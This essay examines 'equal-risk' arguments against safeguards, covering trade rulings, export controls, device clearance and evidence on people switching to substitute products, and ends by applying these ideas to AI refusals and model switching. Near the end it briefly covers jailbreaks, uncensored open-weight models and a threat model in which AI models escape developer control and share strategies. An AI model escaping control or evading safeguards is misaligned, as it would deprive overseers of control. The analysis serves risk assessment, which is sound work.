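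From 1975 Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon unless it had been heat-treated, to protect its own fish from foreign diseases. But it allowed imports of frozen herring for use as bait, and of live ornamental fish. Canada, which exports salmon, complained to the WTO and compared its salmon with these imports. The comparison was a good one because bait goes straight into the water, while most salmon goes to kitchens. The WTO panel found that the herring and the ornamental fish posed at least as great a risk as the salmon.

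The relevant provision is Article 5.5 of the agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. In its 1998 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body required Canada to establish all of the following:

- Australia had chosen different levels of protection in comparable situations. Two situations are comparable if they involve the same or a similar disease, or similar biological and economic damage, and the products do not have to share every disease.
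- The difference was arbitrary or unjustifiable.
- The difference led to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

The last element matters because governments are often inconsistent without meaning to protect anyone's business. The Appellate Body looked for warning signs of protectionism. It noted that the difference in treatment was large and that Australia had not done a proper risk assessment for the salmon. A draft official report in 1995 had recommended allowing some imports, but the final report a year later recommended keeping them out and gave no good explanation for the change. Australia also controlled the movement of salmon within the country much less strictly than imports, even though some fish diseases were already present there.

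Canada won, but Article 5.5 requires consistency, which a government can achieve by relaxing the strict rule or tightening the lax one. In 1999 Australia did some of both, allowing salmon in under conditions and introducing new controls on bait and ornamental fish. A second panel found in 2000 that some of the salmon conditions were still stricter than necessary, and that the state of Tasmania's separate ban on salmon also broke the rules. But it rejected Canada's renewed complaint about inconsistency. The two countries settled later that year.

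### Clove and menthol cigarettes

The United States lost a similar case over cigarettes. In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove, because they attract young smokers, but exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. Menthol cigarettes had about a quarter of the market and clove cigarettes about 0.1%.

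Indonesia relied on Article 2.1 of the WTO agreement on technical rules for products. Once a measure qualifies as such a rule, the test has two main parts. The imported and domestic products must be "like" each other, and the imported product must be treated less favourably.

The WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2012 that whether products are "like" depends on whether they compete, taking into account their physical properties, their uses and consumers' tastes. A product's danger matters only to the extent that it affects competition, for example because buyers avoid it. Two equally deadly products that no consumer would swap for each other are therefore not "like" products. The Appellate Body found that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products, partly because both flavours mask the harshness of tobacco.

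Under the second part, treating imports worse is still lawful if the harm to them comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction that the government applies even-handedly. The United States said it had spared menthol because millions of menthol smokers might need help with withdrawal all at once, and some might buy from smugglers. The Appellate Body was not convinced, because smokers are addicted to nicotine, and menthol smokers could still get it legally from ordinary cigarettes. The availability of an equally dangerous substitute therefore weakened the argument for exempting menthol.

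The ruling did not find that the clove ban was bad health policy. The first WTO panel had rejected Indonesia's separate claim that the ban restricted trade more than necessary, and Indonesia did not appeal that finding. The United States could have complied by banning menthol cigarettes too, or by allowing clove cigarettes again, but it did neither. Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate, and the two countries settled in 2014. The settlement left the clove ban in place and gave Indonesia some trade concessions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

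Both cases depended on trade. If Indonesian companies had made the menthol cigarettes as well as the clove ones, exempting menthol would have been just as odd a health policy, but Indonesia would have had a much weaker case.

### Regulating one product at a time

American constitutional law is much less demanding. In the 1950s Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription from an eye specialist, even though an optician could measure a broken lens and copy it exactly. Shops could still sell ready-made glasses to anyone. The opticians argued that this unequal treatment violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Their argument was reasonable, since someone who picks glasses off a rack is at least as likely to get the wrong ones.

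The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Justice William O. Douglas wrote that reform "may take one step at a time", and that a legislature may deal with the part of a problem that seems most urgent. He added that ready-made glasses might be a small business in Oklahoma, or might pose different problems for regulators. The state did not have to prove either. For ordinary economic rules like this one, the challenger must rule out every rational reason the legislature might have had, which is nearly impossible.

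The government faces a harder test when a rule restricts speech, because leaving similar risks unregulated without explanation can suggest that the official reason is not the real one. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. An expert whose research the state relied on had conceded that violent television had about the same effects as the games, and that even Bugs Bunny cartoons produced such effects. California restricted neither, which the Court took as one sign that the state might be singling out a medium it disliked. The comparison was only part of the reason for the ruling, because the Court also found that the studies did not prove that games caused harm.

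TikTok made a similar argument against the 2024 law that required its Chinese parent company to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The government feared that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users. TikTok and its allies replied that the law left out other apps that could collect just as much data. The law's general provisions covered apps on which people share content, and excluded some review sites, so a shopping app could collect extensive data on its users and still be exempt.

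In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted that data collection is common but upheld the law targeting TikTok. The Court assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech without restricting much more speech than necessary. It said the law could leave out rival apps because the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop." It also found good reasons to single out TikTok, namely the app's size, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to control by a foreign adversary. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had concluded that the law would pass strict scrutiny, the test that California had failed.

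TikTok showed at most that its rivals collected similar data, but the government was worried about who could get that data. An American company that collects the same data does not pose quite the same risk if China has no power over the company. China might still buy or steal the data, though, so the difference is one of degree.

Some critics of TikTok agreed with the company about its rivals but wanted a different remedy. McBrien (2025), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that millions of apps abuse Americans' data and that people need protection from all of them. The Court left the choice of remedy to Congress.

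### Export controls that foreign sellers make useless

US export law has the most direct version of the equal-risk argument. A company may ask the government to lift a national security control because the customer can buy a comparable product elsewhere. The procedure dates from the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Commerce Department's regulations set out the criteria. *Foreign availability* exists only if all of them apply:

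- **Availability in fact.** The country that the control is aimed at makes the product itself or can get it from a third country. An advertisement in a catalogue is weak evidence if the seller cannot deliver.
- **A foreign source.** The supplier is outside the United States. A product does not normally count as available to a friendly country if buyers there need a licence from a government that applies the same controls as the United States.
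- **Comparable quality.** The foreign product is similar in function, technology, performance, ease of maintenance and working life, and in anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.
- **Sufficient quantity.** The foreign supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective. For an adversary, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little to its strength.

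People who make the equal-risk argument often skip the last criterion, quantity. If an army needs 1,000 machine tools and foreign factories can supply 50 of equal quality, the control still keeps up to 950 tools out of the army's hands, even though the foreign tools are just as dangerous as the American ones.

The exporter has to supply reasonable evidence. Under the 1979 act, the government had to accept that evidence unless reliable evidence, such as expert opinion or intelligence, contradicted it. This was sensible because exporters often know the foreign competition better than officials do. But exporters also had money at stake, so the government needed its own experts to check their evidence.

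Even after a finding of foreign availability, the president can keep a control in place if lifting it would harm national security, but must then negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the foreign supply. Under the act, the government had six months to do this, or up to eighteen if the talks were making progress, after which the licence requirement had to end.

### The example of encryption

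American export rules for encryption show how a government can avoid this test. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Keys that short were so weak that in January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used about 250 computers to break one in three and a half hours. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who offered much stronger protection.

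They had evidence that the competitors existed. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of which used strong encryption. But a count of products is weak evidence of how many people use them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, and American companies made many of the most popular programs. Someone with secrets to hide could easily have found a foreign product, but an ordinary user or a careless criminal might not have bothered. The controls could therefore have kept a good deal of traffic readable even though strong foreign products were available.

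When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996, he ordered that the rules on foreign availability would not apply to it. Exporters therefore could not use the foreign availability procedure even if they met every criterion. Clinton had determined that exports could harm American interests even if comparable foreign products existed. He also said that the government could not debate foreign supply in public or in court without revealing secrets, which may well have been true.

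Meanwhile the government tried to get rival products controlled too. In December 1998 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to cover mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. But the agreement did not cover every country that made encryption, and people could already download strong programs for free. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries, after a technical review. Foreign competition was part of the reason, along with pressure from industry and Congress, the growth of online commerce and lawsuits over free speech. The companies won this change through politics rather than through the procedure designed for their complaint. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 again tied a control to what others already supplied, by exempting closed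 models weaker than the best open-weight one.

### Medical devices and chains of comparison

In all these cases someone cited a rival product to challenge a restriction. For medical devices, the FDA makes such comparisons a routine part of getting to market. Most devices that need the agency's review go through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective.

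The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technology, that is enough. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. For example, a maker could compare a new hip implant with an earlier one of a different shape, but could not use a hip implant as the predicate for a heart valve.

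The FDA's 510(k) review saves a lot of work by comparing a new medical device with an earlier one, called a predicate. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and about 1,200 on a full review. The quick route makes sense for a slightly different surgical clamp because doctors already know how clamps behave. But similarity to a predicate is reassuring only if the predicate is safe. When the system began in 1976, Congress allowed devices already on sale to serve as predicates, though nobody had systematically checked their safety. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded in 2011 that the procedure was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it.

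A device cleared by this route can serve as the predicate for the next one, so risk can drift upwards, as in the gas heater example, and reviewers may not notice the individual steps. Suppose a review cannot reliably detect a 5% increase in the failure rate. Ten successive devices, each 5% worse than the last, may then all pass, although the final failure rate is 63% higher than at the start.

The best-known real chain of predicates led to DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain back more than five decades through 95 devices. None had the ASR XL's combination of design features, and surgeons had abandoned some of the early metal-on-metal designs because they failed too often. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation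 within five years. A clinical trial or a direct comparison with the best hips then on the market would have been a much better test than a comparison with predicates that each shared some of the design.

Congress has closed part of this gap. Since 1990, the law has barred makers from using a device as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found that it violates certain rules. But most recalls are voluntary, and a recalled device can still be a lawful predicate. In 2023 the FDA proposed guidance encouraging makers to choose predicates with good safety records and no recalls linked to their design. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has a shortcut for models similar to ones already considered safe, so the choice of reference model matters there too.

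### How the tests compare

Under most of these rules, equal risk does not automatically mean removing the safeguard. The 1991 asbestos ruling came closest to that result, because the court struck down the ban before EPA could correct its analysis. In other cases, the authorities could often extend the safeguard to the rival product, and sometimes they could continue to treat the two products differently.

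| Rule | Who must prove what | What the comparison covers | Drop the safeguard or extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos ruling, 1991 | Challenger produces credible evidence, then EPA must answer it | Harm from the product and from its likely replacements | Dropped unless EPA justifies it again |
| US chemicals law since 2016 | EPA considers alternatives as far as practicable | Whether feasible, safer alternatives will be available in time | Usually neither; a manufacturer may get more time or an exemption |
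| WTO rule in the salmon case | Complaining country proves all three elements | Protection against the same or similar diseases | Either |
| WTO rule in the clove case | Complaining country shows harm to competing imports, then the other side defends its distinction | Products that compete, even if their risks differ | Either |
| US equal protection, ordinary economic rules | Challenger rules out every rational reason | Businesses that pose similar problems | Neither; the legislature may go one step at a time |
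| US free speech | Government justifies the restriction | Whether exempt rivals cast doubt on its stated purpose | Dropped if it fails the test; the legislature may write a broader law |
| Foreign availability | Exporter gives reasonable evidence, then the government checks it | Quality, actual supply and quantity | Dropped, unless the president keeps it while trying to extend it |
| Medical device clearance | Maker shows equivalence | Intended use, technology, safety and effectiveness against an earlier device | The maker avoids a full review, but other controls still apply |

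## When one product is restricted, how many users move to an equally dangerous one?

When regulators and courts restrict a product, they often have to guess how many people will switch to another. Researchers have measured the switching in a few cases where a government or company restricted one product while others that served the same purpose stayed available. The results range from very little switching to so much that the restriction may have caused deaths.

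Researchers can rarely follow individual users, so they usually measure how far deaths from the restricted product fell and how far deaths from its substitutes rose. Dividing the rise by the fall gives the share of the benefit that the substitutes cancelled. That share also depends on how dangerous the substitutes are, so it can be very different from the share of users who switched.

### Household gas in Britain

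In the early 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating was poisonous, and it accounted for more than two-fifths of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually replaced it with safer gas, mainly because that was cheaper to produce. The change is a fairly good natural experiment because nobody timed it to respond to the suicide rate.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) examined suicide rates in Britain from 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell sharply in every group as the gas became less toxic. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor the work of voluntary organisations could have produced this pattern. Suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups by a lot.

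*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. It reports that in England and Wales, gas suicides fell by more than four-fifths between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and all suicides fell by a third. Increases in other methods cancelled only about 8% of the benefit. But the result depends on which years are compared. When the comparison starts before the gas began to change, the review reports a 28% rise in other methods, which leaves room for much more switching.

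Substitution also differed between groups. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel) reanalysed the years from 1950 to 1975 and found that a rise in one other method partly offset the fall among women and younger men, but that this rise was modest among older men.

Several other countries also switched to safer gas, and in Belgium, the Netherlands, West Germany, Japan and Australia the total suicide rate rose afterwards. In Belgium the total rose by nearly nine times as much as gas suicides fell, so even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, displacement would explain only about a ninth of the increase. Other factors must have pushed suicides up. Unrelated factors may also have pushed them down in Britain, so the British result may overstate the benefit of safer gas.

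Lim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing 29 restrictions on various poisons. If people had simply switched methods, suicides by other methods would have risen most where suicides by the restricted poison fell most. They found no such relationship. In the median case, suicides by the restricted poison fell by 1.18 per 100,000 people and suicides by other methods fell by 0.09. This is evidence against complete switching, but suicides by other methods varied so much from place to place that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate amount of switching.

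### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and about 80% of its suicides involved pesticides, which many small farmers kept at home. The government had been banning the most toxic ones in stages since the 1980s. By 2005 the country had 3,772 fewer suicides a year than in 1995, a fall of 44%.

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, studied a later round of bans, which removed three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. They projected the trend in police records from 2001 to 2010 forward and compared the projection with what happened. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected, 394 more suicides by other methods and 495 fewer suicides overall. These figures do not sum exactly because they come from separate statistical models, and the overall figure has a wide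 range of uncertainty, from 191 to 828. In one place the paper gives the rise in other methods as 645, but 394 is more consistent with the overall fall. If 394 is right, the rise in other methods offset about two-fifths of the fall in pesticide suicides.

The share of the benefit cancelled by other methods depends heavily on the projected trend. Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate halved from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.1. Comparing only those two years suggests that other methods cancelled about 5% of the benefit. The higher estimate assumes that suicides by other methods would have kept falling if the government had not banned the pesticides. By either estimate, more than half of the benefit remained, even though other methods were available throughout.

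Part of the explanation is that a substitute may be less lethal. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the effect of a restriction depends on how lethal the restricted method and the person's alternative are, and on how strongly the person intends to die. Farmers went on using other pesticides, so some people probably switched to a less toxic one and survived. They count as displaced users, but the ban may still have saved their lives. Hospital records fit this explanation. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, which covers 2004 to 2019, found that pesticide poisoning became rarer and less often fatal, and that deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to make up the difference.

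Evidence from other countries is similar. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reviews and reported that total suicide rates fell by 7% to 45% in the better studies of pesticide bans. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low quality, so the overall finding that rates fell is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Crime that moves elsewhere

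Police and city governments often try to prevent crime in a particular place with better locks, street lighting or cameras. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested the usual objection, that criminals will simply move elsewhere, against 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 observations of what happened elsewhere. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the project had not covered. One plausible reason is that burglars do not know exactly which areas the cameras cover.

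The 26% is a share of observations, not of criminals who moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, so an observation counts once whether five burglaries moved or five hundred did. The figure also excludes about half of the more than 200 evaluations, because their evaluators had not looked for side effects.

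The amount of crime that moves is a more useful measure, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that projects tend to displace less crime than they prevent. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) similarly found that when police targeted crime hot spots, neighbouring areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. But evaluators mostly look where displacement is easiest to see, such as the next few streets, so they would probably miss a burglar who switched to online fraud.

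### OxyContin and heroin

The reformulation of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, is the best-known case of a restriction that failed because people switched products. Each original pill held a large dose of oxycodone and released it over 12 hours, but people who misused the drug crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was hard to crush. The new pill cost the same and worked equally well for patients who took it as prescribed. Over the next four years, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%.

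Over the same period, the rate of heroin deaths more than tripled. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to test whether the new pill was responsible. If it was, heroin deaths should have risen most where the most people had misused OxyContin. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had nearly identical levels and trends in heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths grew faster in the high-misuse states. The study attributes up to 80% of the 2010–2013 rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation. It found no change in total overdose deaths, because the increase in heroin deaths roughly matched the decrease in deaths from other opioids.

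*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used the timing instead. National heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. None of the seven other opioids the government tracks began to decline at that point, which is evidence against a general crackdown as the cause. The rise was largest in states where heroin was already easy to get and oxycodone use was already high. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented.

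Only some OxyContin users moved to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, in which a third had replaced it with other drugs and 70% of that third had chosen heroin. That is less than a quarter of the whole group, and many of the others presumably kept taking OxyContin. But a user who moves from a pill of known strength to a street drug takes on much more risk, so a minority of users may have been enough to cancel the benefit. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether, so more than nine in ten of those who gave up OxyContin seem to have moved to another drug. The sample was small and came from treatment programmes, so it may not represent users in general.

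Later studies have disputed where the users went. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) used sales records that earlier researchers lacked, covering every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014. OxyContin made up 3% of the oxycodone pills, or about 20% of the oxycodone by strength. Most of the rest were generic pills that people could still crush. By a rough calculation, extra sales of generic oxycodone replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities where OxyContin misuse had been common. Heroin deaths later rose in places with heavy generic use, though the increase was not statistically significant until 2012. When Zhang and Guth left generic pills out of their analysis, they got the same result as the earlier studies, which suggests that earlier researchers had attributed an effect of oxycodone in general to OxyContin.

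Another rival was Opana ER, a strong painkiller. In *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) found that many people moved to Opana ER after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, and that a second wave moved to heroin when Opana ER's maker reformulated it in February 2012. They estimate that total opioid deaths from 2009 to 2016 could have been up to 44% lower if Opana ER had also stopped being an option in 2010. That is the top of a modelled range, but if the true figure is close to it, restricting OxyContin failed largely because a close rival was still available.

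The longer-run results are the most worrying. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the same kind of comparison between states to 2017. States with more OxyContin misuse before the change later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and in overdose deaths overall. They propose that the reformulation gave illegal dealers a large group of new customers, and that the illegal market grew and changed to serve them. The long-run effect is harder to establish than the short-run one, because over seven years states also differed in other ways, such as when fentanyl reached them.

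The studies disagree about which drug people moved to and whether total deaths eventually rose, but none reports that the new pill reduced total deaths.

### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics, food packaging and till receipts, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. When regulators and consumers began to object to it, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), which are similar enough in structure to replace it in products labelled "BPA-free".

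This is a common example of *regrettable substitution*, which means replacing a restricted product with one that proves at least as harmful. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* blames weak testing rules, which let companies sell a new plastic ingredient before anyone has assessed whether it is toxic.

Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies, 25 of which used only laboratory tests outside a living animal. Most found that the substitutes, BPS and BPF, acted on hormones in the same ways as BPA and with potency of the same order of magnitude. Potencies within an order of magnitude can still differ considerably. If BPA's average oestrogenic potency is 1, *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives 1.07 for BPF and 0.32 for BPS. On this measure alone, a company that swapped BPA for the same amount of BPS would have cut the hazard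 by about two-thirds. However, *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* judged BPS to be probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system but less likely to damage DNA or weaken the immune system, and recommended the same legal restrictions for both. The substitutes are still less well studied than BPA, and *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* warns against assuming that they are safer.

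One American study found BPA in 96% of urine samples, BPS in 89% and BPF in 67%. BPA's substitutes have clearly reached most people, but these percentages do not show how much BPA the substitutes replaced or whether anyone's health got worse. The evidence that replacing BPA caused harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence on OxyContin, even though the switching was probably more thorough. A company that makes till receipts needs some chemical to make the print appear, and it can change its supplier for all its customers at once, without shoppers having any say.

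### Why some people switched and others did not

An equally dangerous substitute was available in each of these cases, so availability alone is a poor predictor of how many people will switch.

How many users switch seems to depend heavily on how long the demand lasts. Someone dependent on opioids will keep wanting them and has time to find another source. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and if the crisis passes before the person finds another method, they may never look for one. Lasting demand also attracts suppliers. Dealers could make money selling heroin to former OxyContin users, but no one had a business reason to offer people in a crisis a replacement for poisonous gas.

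How many people switch also depends on how much effort and knowledge switching takes. Generic oxycodone was the same drug from the same pharmacies, and heroin deaths rose most where heroin was already easy to find. Poisonous gas had been in millions of kitchens, and any alternative took some thought and preparation. A small obstacle may stop someone acting on impulse, but it will hardly slow someone who has been planning for weeks.

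When people do switch, the harm they cause or suffer depends on how dangerous the substitute is. Sri Lanka's bans worked better because the remaining pesticides were less toxic, while the OxyContin reformulation worked less well because heroin was more dangerous than the pill.

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed. Researchers studied them partly because the results were striking, so they may not be typical of restrictions.

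### Would people switch between AI models?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many people switch to another AI model after one refuses to help them. Estimates must therefore rely on comparisons with other products, and the results differ by type of user.

AI looks worse in this respect than any of the drug or poison cases, because switching between closed models is so easy. A person who gets a refusal from one chatbot can paste the same question into another within seconds, often for free. But if the second chatbot's safeguards are just as strict, the person has to find a jailbreak or a model without safeguards, which takes more effort.

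Open-weight models are harder to use, at least for now. Tse and colleagues point out that running and adapting the largest ones takes expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among people with plenty of resources. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and the main concern is highly motivated people. But users don't always have to remove the safeguards themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models with safeguards already removed, and classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. The count shows that substitutes exist, but it is weak evidence of how many people move to them after a refusal elsewhere.

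The most important similarity between a person planning a serious attack and an OxyContin user is that the demand persists after a product is restricted. The attacker has no physical craving but may work towards the same goal for months, and a single refusal is unlikely to end the project. The quality of the substitute may matter more here than it did for drugs. Heroin met an opioid user's need at least as well as OxyContin did, but a weaker AI model may fail at the difficult step the attacker needed help with. Like someone in Sri Lanka who switched to a less toxic pesticide, that attacker has found a substitute but can do less damage with it.

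Some people ask on impulse, such as a teenager who is angry with a classmate and wants a way to hurt him, or someone in a suicidal crisis. These people are closer to the suicide cases, and the British and Sri Lankan evidence gives some reason to think that a refusal could help them even though another chatbot might answer. But the effect would probably be smaller, because the gas and pesticide restrictions removed a physical means of dying, while a refusal withholds only information or encouragement, and the person may already have the means.

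Displacement can also make harm harder to detect, as it probably did when opioid users moved from pharmacies to illegal dealers. The developer of a closed model can notice a series of alarming requests and close the account. Tse and colleagues note that if the user moves to an open-weight model, the developer can no longer see what they do. A safeguard that drives a dangerous person from a monitored model to an unmonitored one could therefore do some harm even if the second model is no more capable.

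The replacement of BPA also has a parallel in AI, because many people use AI through an app whose maker pays a developer to use its model. If a new filter blocks too many of the app's requests, the maker can switch models and move all its users at once, perhaps without telling them. Displacement would then depend on a few business decisions about price and quality, and hardly at all on how determined individual users were.

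Developers could measure some of this directly. When one introduces a new filter, its rivals could check whether the kind of request it blocks becomes more common on their own services over the following weeks. They could also compare countries where many people used the first model with countries where few did, much as Alpert and colleagues compared states. That would require competitors to share sensitive data, and it would miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model on a private computer.

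## How can one calculate whether a safeguard still reduces harm?

Even without measurements of how many people switch between AI models, simple arithmetic shows how much switching it would take to cancel a safeguard's benefit. Suppose that people are trying to do harm with product A, and that product B is also available. The calculation needs five numbers:

- **N** is the number of people who attempt harm with A.
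- **b** is the share of them that the safeguard blocks.
- **s** is displacement, the share of blocked people who switch to B.
- **qA** is the probability that an attempt with A succeeds.
- **qB** is the probability that an attempt with B succeeds.

Without the safeguard, these people cause N × qA harms. With it, those who get past the safeguard cause N × (1 − b) × qA harms, and those who switch cause N × b × s × qB. Subtracting the harms with the safeguard from the harms without it gives:

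Harm averted = N × b × (qA − s × qB)

Suppose 1,000 people attempt harm, the safeguard blocks 90% of them, and 2% of unblocked attempts with A succeed. Without the safeguard, there would be 20 harms. This calculation leaves out the safeguard's burden on legitimate users.

| Situation | s | qB | Harms with the safeguard | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is equally dangerous and 60% switch | 0.6 | 0.02 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
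| B is equally dangerous and everyone switches | 1 | 0.02 | 20 | 0 |
| B is more dangerous and 80% switch | 0.8 | 0.03 | 23.6 | −3.6 |
| B is less dangerous and everyone switches | 1 | 0.01 | 11 | 9 |

In the first row, the safeguard blocks 900 people, and 540 of them switch to B and cause 10.8 harms with it. The 100 people who get past the safeguard cause 2 harms with A.

If the two products are equally dangerous, the formula simplifies to N × b × qA × (1 − s). As long as the safeguard blocks anyone, equal risk cancels its benefit only if every blocked person switches (s = 1). If 90% switch, the safeguard still averts 1.8 harms.

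If B is more dangerous than A, the safeguard breaks even when s, the share of people who switch, equals qA divided by qB. In the third row, the break-even share is two-thirds, but 80% of people switch, so the safeguard increases harm overall. In the same way, a minority of OxyContin users could cancel the benefit of the new pill by moving to heroin.

The share of people the safeguard blocks affects the size of the result but not its sign. With the numbers in the first row, a filter that blocked only 30% of people would still avert 2.4 harms. With those in the third row, blocking more people would increase harm.

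### When averages mislead

The formula uses averages, but the people who switch may be the most dangerous ones. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people are skilled and succeed 8% of the time with either product, while the other 800 are casual and succeed 0.5% of the time. Without a safeguard, there are still 20 harms. The safeguard blocks 90% of each group, and all the blocked skilled people switch, but only half the blocked casual ones do. Overall displacement is 60%, as in the first row, but the 360 people who give up are all casual and would have caused only 1.8 harms. Using the averages would have put the number of harms prevented at 7.2.

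*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers from opportunists in a mathematical model of whether a developer should release an AI model's weights. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, use a foreign one or buy access through a middleman. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Commey also assumes that switching takes time. In his illustrative settings, a sophisticated attacker who cannot use the restricted model takes about a year on average to find an adequate substitute, with the same chance of success at every moment. At that rate, 38% of such attackers would have a substitute after six months, 61% after a year and 94% after three years. A safeguard could therefore prevent a lot of harm in its first year but very little in its third, unless someone used the time to prepare.

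The number of people who attempt harm can also depend on the safeguard. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used the image editor in xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. At the peak, around the start of 2026, it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Open-weight models that could make such images had been available since 2022. Many of the people who made them with Grok probably would not have bothered without a poorly protected mainstream product, although nobody knows how many.

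### Harm that nobody is looking for

Most people harmed by a chatbot's mistakes were not trying to cause harm, so a safeguard that prevents the mistake gives them no reason to switch to another chatbot. Suppose that chatbots A and B each answer health questions for 10 million people a year, and that each gives one user in a million advice that seriously injures them, for a total of 20 injuries a year. If A's developer fixes the fault and its users keep using A, the total falls to 10. The fix prevents 10 injuries a year even though B is as dangerous as before.

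A safeguard prevents fewer injuries if it stops people from getting what they came for. If A refuses all health questions, half of its users might ask B instead, and 5 of those users would be injured. The refusal would then prevent 5 injuries instead of 10, and some of the people who gave up might have needed the advice. For accidents, displacement therefore depends largely on how well the developer designs the safeguard.

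Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the risk that an AI model escapes its developer's control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing this kind of event, a second could double the probability. More precisely, if n models each have a probability p of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 2, the chance that at least one model fails is 1.99%, slightly less than double the risk from one model because both might fail. With ten models it is 9.6%. If one of two developers eliminated the risk from its own model, the chance of a failure would fall from 1.99% to 1%, even though the rival's model was as dangerous as before.

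Models may not fail independently, because developers use similar training methods and overlapping data, and some train their models on other models' outputs. The same unusual situation could make several models fail. If two models each have a 1% chance of failing and always fail together, the chance of at least one failure is 1%, and fixing one model leaves it at 1%. This supports the equal-risk argument if one failure would be as catastrophic as two. If each failure adds the same amount of damage, fixing one model still halves the expected damage.

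Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make each harder to control. The formula would then underestimate the danger of adding a second model.

### Three conditions for misuse

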